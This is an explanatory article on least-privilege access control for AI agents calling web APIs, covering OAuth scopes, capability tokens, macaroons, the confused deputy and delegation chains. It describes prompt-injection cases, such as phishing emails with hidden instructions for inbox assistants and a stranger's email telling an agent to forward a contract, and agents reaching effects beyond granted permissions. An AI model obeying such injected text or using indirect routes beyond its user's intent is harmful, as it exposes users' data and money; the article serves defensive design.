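# Least-privilege permissions for autonomous AI agents acting through web APIs

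## How an agent acts through web APIs, and what least privilege asks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which calls to make to outside services in order to finish a task. A person states the task in ordinary language. The model picks an operation, the program around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small request that involves both reading and writing: a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent mail, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file.

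Agents reach many of these services through web APIs (application programming interfaces), which are sets of addresses that other programs can send requests to. An endpoint is one address together with one operation. The service receives no direct information about the person who wanted the task done, so it accepts or refuses a request based on the request itself and the credential sent with it. An agent's credentials, and the services that accept them, therefore determine what it can do to someone's data. The usual advice on how much access to give an agent is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs.

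### The path of a single call

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's project meeting to Friday and tell the attendees. The agent uses a calendar API and a mail API.

The model receives the user's sentence and descriptions of the available tools. Each description names an operation, such as listing events, changing an event or sending a message, and specifies the details it requires. The model produces only text, so it cannot contact the calendar itself. When that text is a tool call, with the tool's name, the meeting's identifier and the new time, the surrounding program acts on it. Granados (2026) observes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that without tools, the user has to carry out the model's suggestions by hand, opening the calendar and sending the email.

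Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. When the MCP project released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol divides the work among a host, clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The host is the application the user runs. It holds the conversation with the model, obtains the user's consent and enforces security policy. The host creates one client for each tool server, and each client communicates only with its own server. One server might offer the calendar tools and another the mail tools, and by design neither can read the whole conversation or see into the other. To move an event, the calendar server receives the event and its new time, but not necessarily the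 reason for the change.

The tool server turns the tool call into an HTTP request, the kind of message a browser sends to a website. Google's *Events* reference page specifies the PATCH method, which makes a partial update, for changing an existing event. The request goes to that event's address, with the new times in the body. It also carries an access token, a string that shows the service that the sender is authorized. The user approved issuing the token earlier, usually under a standard called OAuth, and the token comes with scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar.

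The calendar service then checks that the token is valid and has at least one scope that the operation accepts. Google accepts any of four scopes for changing an event. One of them, according to Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, lets a program view and edit events on all the user's calendars. A separate scope that only allows viewing events is not among the four. If the check succeeds, the service changes the event and returns the updated version, which the agent passes to the model. If it fails, the service returns an error. The service makes this decision regardless of what the client has on record. In a forum post titled *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes"*, a developer described getting this kind of error when trying to send a message, even though the developer's own file listed a scope that covers all of a user's mail.

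To notify the attendees, the agent makes a second call, to the mail API, which has its own permission check. Google offers one scope for sending mail, another for viewing messages and settings, and a broader one for reading, composing and sending. It advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. The sending scope is enough for a plain announcement.

Neither check involves the user's original sentence. If the same token covers both meetings, the calendar service accepts a request to move the wrong one just as it accepts a request to move the right one.

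### Least privilege in 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of least privilege in 1975, long before web APIs, as the sixth of eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under it, every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason, on a page reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), was to limit the damage from an accident or error, which can happen without an attacker. They added that fewer privileges mean fewer interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper use less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects it. Two of their other principles support this one: the default should be no access, and the system should check every access to every object. Their glossary illustrates "permission" by contrasting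 reading with writing, so the idea of granting one without the other is at least as old as the principle.

Least privilege works best for a program whose needs somebody can write down before it runs. A backup program needs to copy files but not to install software. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) gives the example of a solitaire game, which needs to draw in its window, take the player's input and perhaps save a game. Operating systems at the time also let it read the player's email. Phone apps fit the pattern fairly well. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an Android app generally has a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can select permissions from a list and show them to the user at installation, and an analyst can compare the app's code with those permissions.

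Permissions can be too broad even when a job's needs are fixed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows held more privilege than they needed. These workflows are automated jobs on the code-hosting service, and their steps are written in advance, so their permissions could be tightened to match. Agents inherit this loose practice, but their steps are not written in advance, so their permissions cannot be tightened in the same way.

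### What is different about an agent

Christodorescu and colleagues write that with an agent "there is no app developer and there is no app". There is only a task, which is stated in natural language and can change. Their example is an instruction to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a tool for managing software projects. The smallest sufficient policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. Wiping the agent's working memory and creating a new policy is safe, but it discards everything the agent has learned. Without the wipe, the policy has to change while the memory still contains untrusted text.

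A case from Parkinson and colleagues shows what happens when permissions are not adjusted to the task. A coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of token gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be enough until the user asks the assistant to repair a failing build, which requires writing code.

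Some researchers propose using the text of an agent's task to set its permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that enterprises settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset a human employee's access for every task, whereas software can compute an agent's permissions when it receives a task. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never gets, however capable it becomes. *Trident* (2026) describes a case that makes this difficult, in which an agent has to pay an invoice but only an email it will read later names the payee. *Trident* fixes the form of the permission beforehand, including a cap on the amount, and allows the payee to be filled in later.

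The meeting agent is in the same position. The instruction "Tell the attendees" shows that the agent must send mail, but the attendees' names are in the calendar event, which it hasn't opened yet. The text of a task often determines which kinds of operation are necessary, but not which objects and people they will involve. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines least privilege for agents at several levels, which the meeting example can illustrate.

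| Level | What the limit governs | For the agent moving a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model has in view | Calendar and mail tools, no payment tool |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No announcement until the calendar has accepted the new time |
| Argument | The object, recipient or amount in a call | This event, these attendees |
| Data | How much of a result reaches the model | Times and names, without private notes |
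| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | A helper that drafts the message cannot edit the calendar |

A Google token for editing events on all the user's calendars does not restrict the arguments of an API call, such as which event to edit, so an agent that can use it to move one meeting can also move the others.

### Mistakes and misleading text

An agent with valid credentials can do damage by mistake, which is the kind of accident Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. In Google's calendar API, a list sent in an update replaces the old one. If an agent tries to add one guest by sending a guest list with only that person on it, it removes everybody else. The agent's token is valid and permits the operation, so the service accepts the request.

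Attackers can exploit an agent through prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly follows text in something it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this happens because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text from a web form could run as a command, and engineers fixed it by passing commands and data separately. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its permissions on the outsider's behalf. He advises designers to assess the worst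 an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit those tools by means that do not rely on a language model.

Attackers are already putting such text into email. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported research by the security company Barracuda on messages that combine an ordinary lure for the human reader with hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. One invoice email contained instructions to add a false priority item about new payment details for a vendor, so that an employee might wire money to the attacker. The research shows that attackers are using this method, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the research does not establish how often the method works.

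Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents are useful partly because they follow instructions they find along the way, so an agent that disregarded all of them would be less useful. An agent summarising one issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both, and a tool's documentation is also outside text that tells the agent what to do. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. For example, a note in the calendar event asking whoever moves the meeting to rebook the room could be a reasonable request from the organiser, or it could come from a stranger who sent the invitation.

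### Permission and authority

If an agent might make mistakes or be deceived, the permissions it lacks matter more than its good behaviour. How much protection this gives depends on the difference between permission and authority. Miller and Shapiro define permission as what a program may do to objects it can access directly, and authority as all the effects it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a certain file, but Alice does, and she may also send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, though his permissions have not changed. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined these informal notions formally.

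The meeting agent shows that the gap exists even without an attacker. Suppose its user grants it only the permission to edit events, and no mail permissions, so it cannot send messages. Google's operation for changing an event has an optional setting that makes the calendar service notify all the guests. If the agent moves the meeting with this setting on, the guests receive notifications, even though the agent never called the mail API and any such call would have failed. The calendar service plays Alice's part by sending the notifications for the agent. The same permission covers the event's description, and guests can be notified when it changes, so the agent also has some influence over what they are told.

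This is convenient for a legitimate task, because the agent can notify the attendees without mail permission. But the same list of permissions does not stop the agent from contacting people when a user has withheld mail permission for that purpose.

Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound a program's authority. An analyst can look only at the arrangement of permissions and assume that every program does the worst it can. This can reliably show that a program lacks some authority, but otherwise shows only that it might have it. Taking account of how the programs actually behave gives a tighter bound, but the analyst has to know that behaviour, and with a web API much of it depends on code that someone else runs and can change. Parkinson and colleagues apply the idea to agents. They define an agent's "effective authority" as every operation on a resource that it can cause its deployment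 to perform at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. They estimate this from the active grants and exclude undeclared credentials and channels, so the estimate misses any authority that comes from those.

Miller and Shapiro remark that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. It matters most for the simplest restriction on an agent, letting it read but not write. With only the scopes for viewing events and mail, the meeting agent could look up the meeting and its guests, but the calendar service should refuse its request to change the time. This restriction settles what the agent may do directly, but the agent might still cause a write through an endpoint that changes something while requiring only read permission, through a stronger token stored where the agent can read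 it, or through a chain of permitted calls that ends with another program acting on the agent's output. The invoice email needed none of these routes, since the employee who read the summary would have made the payment. It therefore remains an open question whether withholding write permission limits everything an agent can change or only what it can change directly.

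## Capabilities: credentials that name the object and the action

The calendar token in the meeting example covers every event, and each request names the one to change. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names an object and permits stated operations on it, so an agent whose only capability is for Thursday's meeting has no token it can use on any other event. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn.

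### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

A table can hold all the permissions in a small system, with a row for each person or program and a column for each object.

| | Thursday's meeting | Friday's lunch | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | view, change | view, change | read, send |
| Meeting agent | view, change | none | none |
| Mail summariser | none | none | read |

An access-control list is one column of the access matrix, stored with the object. When a request arrives, the service identifies the caller and looks for its name in the list. A capability system instead gives each program its own row, as a set of capabilities. The program presents the capability it wants to use, and the service checks that the capability is genuine and covers the operation, without needing to know the caller's name.

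Because the same table underlies access lists and capabilities, people often treat them as interchangeable. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), for instance, presents them as two views of one set of permissions. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this the Equivalence Myth in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They object that the table is a snapshot, which leaves out how programs refer to objects and how the entries change over time. Under an access list, a program needs a separate name for the object, such as a file path, and knowing the name gives it no rights. The list must also name its callers. Running programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep a list of them current, so in practice access lists name user accounts, and every program a user starts gets that account's rights. A program with capabilities can start a helper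 and give it only some of them.

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself for the right people, without a key. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks for a file by name, and the system grants or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under.

An OAuth access token falls between a capability and ambient authority. Like a capability, it works for a program that presents it. But in a typical agent, the tool server attaches the same token to every call, whichever event the model selects, so the authority is ambient with respect to the model's choices.

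### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the standard example of what can go wrong, a story it describes as nearly true. The story took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Customers could run a compiler, and they could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. The statistics file was in a system directory, so they gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory.
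3. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which saw the licence and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy describes problems with the obvious repairs. If the compiler blocked writes outside the customer's own directory, it would stop customers who had good reasons to write elsewhere. Blocking writes to the system directory would stop people with legitimate access who wanted output there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmer wrote the code. Blocking writes to the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and every new one would require another change to the compiler. The debugging code was correct until the staff added the licence.

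Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file eventually required fourteen logical operators. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give, and knowing its name would not help.

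### The same structure in a mailbox

Suppose an agent holds one token for a user's whole mailbox, with permission to read, send and delete. The user asks it to go through the unread messages and answer the routine ones. One unread message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward an older message about a contract to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, the agent finds the contract message and forwards it using a valid token.

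The stranger has no permission to read the mailbox, just as the customer had none to write to the billing file. In both cases, the deputy used its own permission on an object that an outsider chose. The service cannot detect this from the request, because the agent would send the same request if the user had asked it to send the message to that address.

The compiler received the customer's file name in a particular place, so a programmer could make it use the customer's capability there and its own elsewhere. A language model, however, has no such separation, so it cannot reliably keep track of who supplied which name. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it, since a program that tries every key until one works is still at risk. An agent would likewise gain little from a hundred narrow tokens if its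 software automatically picked whichever one fit the model's request.

With agents, then, most of the protection comes from withholding capabilities. The host application could give the agent one capability to read the stranger's message and another to save one draft reply to its sender. The stranger's message could still mention the contract message, but the agent could not open it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a proposed extension to OAuth, acknowledges that text can still steer an agent anywhere within the scope of its token. In this example, the stranger could influence the wording of the draft. And if the user wants a summary of the whole mailbox, the agent needs to read all of it.

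### How a holder narrows a token

If only the service can issue narrow tokens, each new restriction requires a request to the service. Attenuation, deriving a weaker credential from a stronger one, can avoid this. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token that any holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short value. Nobody can compute that value without the key, or work back from the value to the key. The service keeps a secret root key K and chooses an identifier id. For caveats c₁ to cₙ, the signature is the last value in this chain:

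```
s₀ = HMAC(K, id)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)
...
sₙ = HMAC(sₙ₋₁, cₙ)
```

Each HMAC value is the key for the next step, and the macaroon contains only the final one, which is its signature. A holder can add a caveat by using the current signature as the key. Removing the last caveat requires the previous signature, and computing that from the current one would mean inverting HMAC. To verify a macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the signature, and checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

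Suppose a calendar service accepted macaroons, and the host held one for the user's whole calendar, with signature s₀. At 14:00 the user asks the agent to move the meeting. The host adds three caveats:

```
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "event = project meeting")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = change")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 14:10")
```

It gives the agent the identifier, the three caveats and s₃, but withholds the earlier signatures. If the agent tries to change Friday's lunch, the event caveat is false and the service refuses. If the agent deletes the time caveat from the list, the service's chain ends at s₂, which does not match s₃. The agent can add a caveat with a 15:00 limit, but the earlier limit still applies, so the token expires at 14:10.

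Caveats can also restrict the arguments in a request. For example, a caveat requiring the guest-notification setting to be off would stop the meeting agent from using that setting to notify guests without mail permission. But someone has to know the setting exists and think to restrict it.

The same difficulty arises when a service changes. Birgisson and colleagues consider a store that offers only reading and issues tokens without an operation caveat. If the operators later add a delete operation, the old tokens may permit it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that the service refuse new operations to old tokens by default, or that tokens name the version of the service they apply to. Without such a safeguard, an agent whose token is read-only just because the service offers no other operations may later be able to change data with it.

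The calendar service can't check some conditions itself, such as whether the user has just approved the new time. For these, a holder can add a third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service. The caveat contains a fresh key in two encrypted copies, one for the calendar service and one for the approval service. The approval service checks the condition and uses the key to issue a second macaroon, perhaps valid for a few seconds, which the agent presents with the first. The calendar service can verify this proof without a direct relationship with the approval service.

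The scheme takes little compute. On the 2014 paper's test server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while one signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. Its main drawback is that a service needs the root key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also forge one, so every verifier has to be trustworthy. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. Prakash (2026) writes in *AIP* that Biscuit lets others check a token without sharing a secret and has a richer language for conditions.

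### Why the limit holds along a chain

The rule for delegation is that a delegate's rights are a subset of the delegator's. Let R(t) be the set of requests that a token t permits. Adding a caveat c keeps only the requests in R(t) that also satisfy c, and this smaller collection cannot contain anything that was not in R(t). If the user's host passes a narrowed token to an agent, and the agent narrows it again for a helper, then

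R(helper's token) ⊆ R(agent's token) ⊆ R(host's token).

The last token in a chain permits nothing that the first did not, no matter how many steps separate them. This holds even if the agents in between are dishonest or incompetent, as long as the service checks the whole chain.

"Weaker" here means having a subset of the original token's rights. The example token permits only the change operation, so the agent cannot use it to let a helper view the event, even though viewing seems a lesser right than changing. The host would have to issue another token for viewing.

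*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a research prototype, turns the rule into conditions that a gateway can test. A delegated token, or child token, must keep the same action and resource as its parent. Its call budget and expiry time may not exceed the parent's, and it must allow strictly fewer further delegations, so every chain ends. Because these conditions compare each child only with its parent, a parent with a budget of one call could give that same budget to each of five children and still meet them. Limiting the total number of calls therefore also requires a shared count.

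In addition to the subset rule, Niyikiza's draft requires each derived token to include a hash of its parent, which ties it to the original task. Suppose an agent holds tokens for two tasks with compatible rights and derives a helper's token from the first. Without the hash, someone could present the helper's token as if it came from the second, and every comparison of rights would pass.

The rule limits what a delegate can do with the delegated token, but the delegate may have other credentials. If the meeting agent sends a message to a helper that already holds a mailbox token, the helper can act on the message with its own permission. This is again the gap between permission and authority, and it can produce another confused deputy. Narrowing can also do harm. Niyikiza points out that a compromised agent in the middle of a chain can choose restrictions that serve an attacker. For example,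 if its token permits payment to any of ten suppliers, it can pass on a token that permits payment only to the wrong one.

### Revocation, leakage and auditing

Miller and colleagues argue that access granted through a capability can be revoked. They accept critics' long-standing objection that nobody can take back the capability itself, whereas an administrator can delete a name from an access list. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, where all three are programs. She creates a forwarder that passes messages on to Carol, gives Bob a capability to the forwarder, and keeps a control that switches it off. When she uses the control, Bob still has his capability, but neither he nor anyone he shared it with can use it to reach Carol.

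Another objection is that capabilities leak. In 1984 Boebert described a system with a secret and a public level, where secret programs may read public storage but must not write to it. A public program saves its own capability to write to public storage in that storage. A secret program reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets out. Miller and colleagues reply that this assumes a capability can go wherever data can. Most capability systems distinguish capabilities from data, and a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. Giving a group of programs no connection to the outside is therefore enough to confine them.

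In a 2015 mailing-list exchange quoted by Frantz (2015), Jerry Leichter complained that the paper answers such objections by bringing in extensions to the capability model. The paper maintains that nearly all real capability systems work the way it describes. But it also says that both objections hold when capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and hand on, and this matters more for web tokens. A macaroon is a string of text, so an agent that can see its token can paste it into an email, and no operating system will prevent this.

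Web services therefore need substitutes. A gateway can take the forwarder's role by keeping the real credential and giving the agent a token that works only at the gateway, provided the agent has no other path to the service. Birgisson and colleagues recommend tokens that expire within seconds, or caveats that require fresh proof that the token is still valid. Niyikiza's draft relies on short lifetimes. It leaves revoking individual tokens out of scope and describes this as a trade-off of checking tokens offline.

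The draft also ties each token to a private key that the holder must use to sign every call, so a copied token is useless without the key. A reviewer, Neil, objected that the wider token remains valid after a narrower one is derived from it, and asked what prevents an agent from replaying the wider token. The key requirement partly addresses this, since a thief would also need the wider token's key. But the delegating agent still holds the wider token, so giving a helper a narrower one does not restrict the delegating agent.

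Auditing is harder to settle, and *Capability Myths Demolished* does not treat it as a separate myth. An access list shows who can reach an object. If holders can derive tokens offline, the service has no such list and can detect a derived token only when someone uses it. The token's signed chain then gives a good record of that use, including each delegation that led to it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also put a reference to the original authorization decision inside each token. Neither record shows how many unused copies exist. Access lists are also limited, because an entry for a user's account does not distinguish the user from the agents that run under that account.

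### Capability tokens for agents in 2025 and 2026

Capability systems for agents have seen little adoption, and most are proposals, drafts or prototypes. Prakash describes OAuth as the most widely deployed authorization framework. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommended macaroons and Biscuits for decentralized networks of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, suggested that "it may be possible" to build delegation tokens on these formats, but Prakash notes that no protocol or implementation came with the suggestion.

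Several authors have since proposed additions to OAuth. Niyikiza's draft dates from June 2026. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, proposed a similar token chain in July, and *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) followed in August with a design meant to converge with Niyikiza's. These are working documents, and the standards body's page for Niyikiza's draft lists it as an individual submission with no place yet in the publication process. Macaroons also lacked a standard before agents became common, and Madden (2024) gave this as a reason not to use them.

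The prototypes suggest that capabilities add too little delay to be an obstacle. Prakash's implementation added 2.35 milliseconds to a multi-agent run, less than 0.1% of the total time, and rejected all 600 attack attempts in the author's tests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested theirs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 45.63% to 5.09% with the older GPT-4o. On tasks without attacks, completion fell by 7.2 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.1 points with GPT-4o.

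Those figures reflect both capability tokens and a check on where sensitive arguments came from, and the benchmark results do not separate the two effects. The check rejects, for example, a payee who appears only in an untrusted document. A smaller test in the same paper suggests that a token's contents matter more than its lifetime. When the researchers limited only how long and how often the agent could act, it made eight calls before its budget ran out. The full system blocked all three malicious calls and let the legitimate work finish. The researchers wrote the policies themselves from the benchmark's tools and tasks, ran each condition once, and left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

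Common agent platforms have nothing comparable built in. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, along with Anthropic's Agent Skills and MCP, and found that none had a formal capability model that limits an extension to the capabilities it declares. OpenClaw extensions ran with all of the agent's system privileges, and MCP servers described their tools' inputs and outputs but not the access the tools needed. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, all of which lacked authentication.

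## How OAuth delegates access to an agent

Few web services accept capability tokens, so an agent usually reaches them with an OAuth access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the practice that OAuth replaces, in which people gave a program their password. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The account's owner could not limit that access to part of the account or to a period of time, and could end it only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that used it. With OAuth, the program gets its own credential, which can allow less access than the account has.

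### The parties and the authorization-code flow

OAuth defines four roles. In the meeting example, the resource owner is the user, and the client is the software around the model. The authorization server signs the user in and issues tokens, and the resource server is the calendar API. One company often runs both servers. The language model has no separate role because OAuth treats the client as a single program, regardless of how its actions are chosen.

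The authorization-code flow is a common way for a client to get a token:

1. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The request includes the client's identifier, the scopes it wants and the address to which the browser should return.
2. The authorization server signs the user in and asks for consent, usually on a screen that names the client and the access it wants.
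3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code. The code works once, and the standard recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The client sends the code straight to the authorization server, which checks that it issued this code to this client. The server replies with an access token and sometimes a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens without asking the user again.
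5. The client attaches the access token to each call, and the calendar API checks it before acting.

The password never reaches the client, and the access token never passes through the browser, where other software might read it. A thief could still intercept the code in step 3. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires an addition called PKCE. The client generates a secret before step 1, sends only a value derived from it, and reveals the secret in step 4, so someone who has stolen only the code cannot exchange it for a token.

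These measures protect the credentials, but step 2 determines how much access the agent gets. Hardt leaves the user to review the requested scope and decide whether to approve it. In his example, a printing service asks for access to someone's photos, and the purpose is clear from the request. An agent's consent screen shows the same calendar permission whether the user later asks the agent to move one meeting or clear a whole month.

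For agents that run with no user present, such as one that files reports every night, OAuth has a client-credentials grant. The client gets a token under its own identity, with access arranged in advance and no consent screen. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft writes, without giving figures, that teams consistently fail to establish whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated scope or a mix of the two. After an incident, their logs may show which tool ran but not who authorized the action. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and separate roles for reading and writing.

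### What a scope settles and what it leaves to the server

A scope is a string, and OAuth itself gives it no meaning. The authorization server defines the strings it accepts. A client can request several at once, in any order, and each one adds to the access. If A(s) is the set of requests that a service accepts under scope s, a token with scopes s₁ to sₙ permits

A(s₁) ∪ A(s₂) ∪ … ∪ A(sₙ).

Each OAuth scope adds to the requests a client can make, so a client with a scope for editing all events cannot exclude medical appointments by adding another scope. The service would have to offer a narrower scope. Each caveat added to a macaroon, by contrast, further restricts the requests it permits.

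The authorization server may ignore some or all of the permissions a client requests, because of its own policy or the user's instructions, but it must inform the client if the permissions granted differ from those requested. An agent can therefore end up with fewer permissions than its developer asked for, so its software has to read the server's reply to find out which ones it has.

Hardt's standard requires the API to check a token's expiry and scope on every call, but leaves the method to the service. The service also decides which operations each scope covers, so it could accept a scope with "read" in its name for an operation that changes data. To know what a read scope permits, somebody has to check the service's own list of operations or test them.

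The user's own rights are a further limit, which the service has to enforce separately. Suppose a colleague has shared a calendar with the user for viewing only. A scope for editing events lets the agent edit on the user's behalf, so it should not let the agent change the colleague's calendar. If U is the set of requests that the user could make, the service should accept only

U ∩ (A(s₁) ∪ A(s₂) ∪ … ∪ A(sₙ)).

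*Security Best Practices*, a Model Context Protocol guide for developers, lists among common mistakes treating a token's scopes as sufficient without authorization logic on the server, and changing what a scope means without giving it a new version. Such a change in meaning could give an agent more access than its user approved.

### Resource indicators

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has added several extensions that let a client make more specific requests than a list of scopes allows. An authorization server may issue tokens for many APIs, and a scope such as `channels:write` describes a kind of access without identifying the API. One extension, the 2020 standard *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707) by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, introduced a `resource` parameter that the client uses to identify the API it intends to call.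 The authorization server can then restrict the token to that API, which becomes the token's audience, and other APIs should refuse it.

In one of the standard's examples, a user approves access to a calendar and to contacts in a single step. The client first requests a token for the calendar, and the token it receives has only the calendar scope. Later it uses its refresh token to get a separate token for the contacts. An attacker who compromised the calendar service could not use the calendar token to read the contacts. But the refresh token still covers both services, so the extension does little to restrict the client.

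Combining services in one token can also grant more than anyone intended. Suppose an authorization server uses the scopes `read` and `write` for both APIs, and an agent needs to write to the calendar but only to read the contacts. If it requests everything in one token, the rights it asks for are

{read, write} × {calendar, contacts},

which includes writing to the contacts. Campbell and colleagues advise the authorization server to remove scopes that an API does not need, and encourage clients to name one API per token. With two tokens, the agent can request `read` and `write` for the calendar and `read` alone for the contacts. Separate tokens also avoid another problem, which is that any API that receives a shared bearer token can use it at the others.

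A resource indicator usually identifies a whole API. The standard advises clients to give the API's base address, with enough detail to distinguish customers who share a server. The indicator can therefore keep a calendar token from working on the mailbox, but it is not designed to limit the token to one meeting.

### Token exchange, impersonation and delegation

An agent may pass part of its work to a helper, and a tool server may need to call another service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange one token for another at the authorization server. In its main example, an API trades the token it received for a new one that works at a backend service for one minute.

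The new token can represent the relationship between the user and the program in two ways. Under impersonation, it identifies only the user. The receiving service treats the program as the user, within the token's limits, and may have no way to tell the difference. Under delegation, the token identifies both. The user is the subject, and an `act` entry identifies the program that is acting:

```
{
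  "sub": "user",
  "act": {
    "sub": "drafting-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "meeting-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here the meeting agent has passed its access to a drafting helper, which now makes the calls. If the helper sends a wrong message, the mail service can record that the helper sent it on the user's behalf. With impersonation, the log would show only the user.

An `act` entry can hold only identity information, so it cannot give one program in the chain an earlier expiry time or fewer permissions. The standard also requires services to base access decisions only on the main contents of the token and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. The mail service may refuse the drafting helper, but it must not refuse a request just because an agent it distrusts appears earlier in the chain.

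Exchanging a token does not have to narrow the permissions it grants, unlike adding a caveat to a macaroon. Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a weaker token and suggest using scopes to limit abuse, but they leave the amount of narrowing to local policy. The original token normally remains valid after the exchange, and revoking it does not necessarily revoke the new one.

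### Rich authorization requests

Neither extension lets the meeting agent ask for permission to change one particular event. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), introduced a parameter called `authorization_details` for permissions that need more than a name. It carries a list of structured objects, each with a type that determines which other fields it can have. If a calendar service defined a type for changing events, the agent's request could contain this:

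```
{
  "type": "calendar_event_change",
  "identifier": "project-meeting",
  "actions": ["change_time"],
  "new_date": "Friday",
  "notify_guests": false
}
```

The standard requires the `type` field and defines `identifier` and `actions` as common fields. The last two fields are invented for this example, but a service may define such fields for its own types. The consent screen could then show one meeting and one new date. The service could refuse a call that changed another event or used the guest-notification setting to contact people. This resembles the macaroon with three caveats, except that the client must get each new permission from the authorization server.

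This precision requires each service to define the type, show it clearly to the user and enforce every field. Two calendar services may also describe the same change differently. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that the standard gives clients no way to look up what a type means, so they rely on agreements made in advance. That may be manageable for a payment app written for one bank, but it is harder for a general-purpose agent that first encounters a service in the middle of a task.

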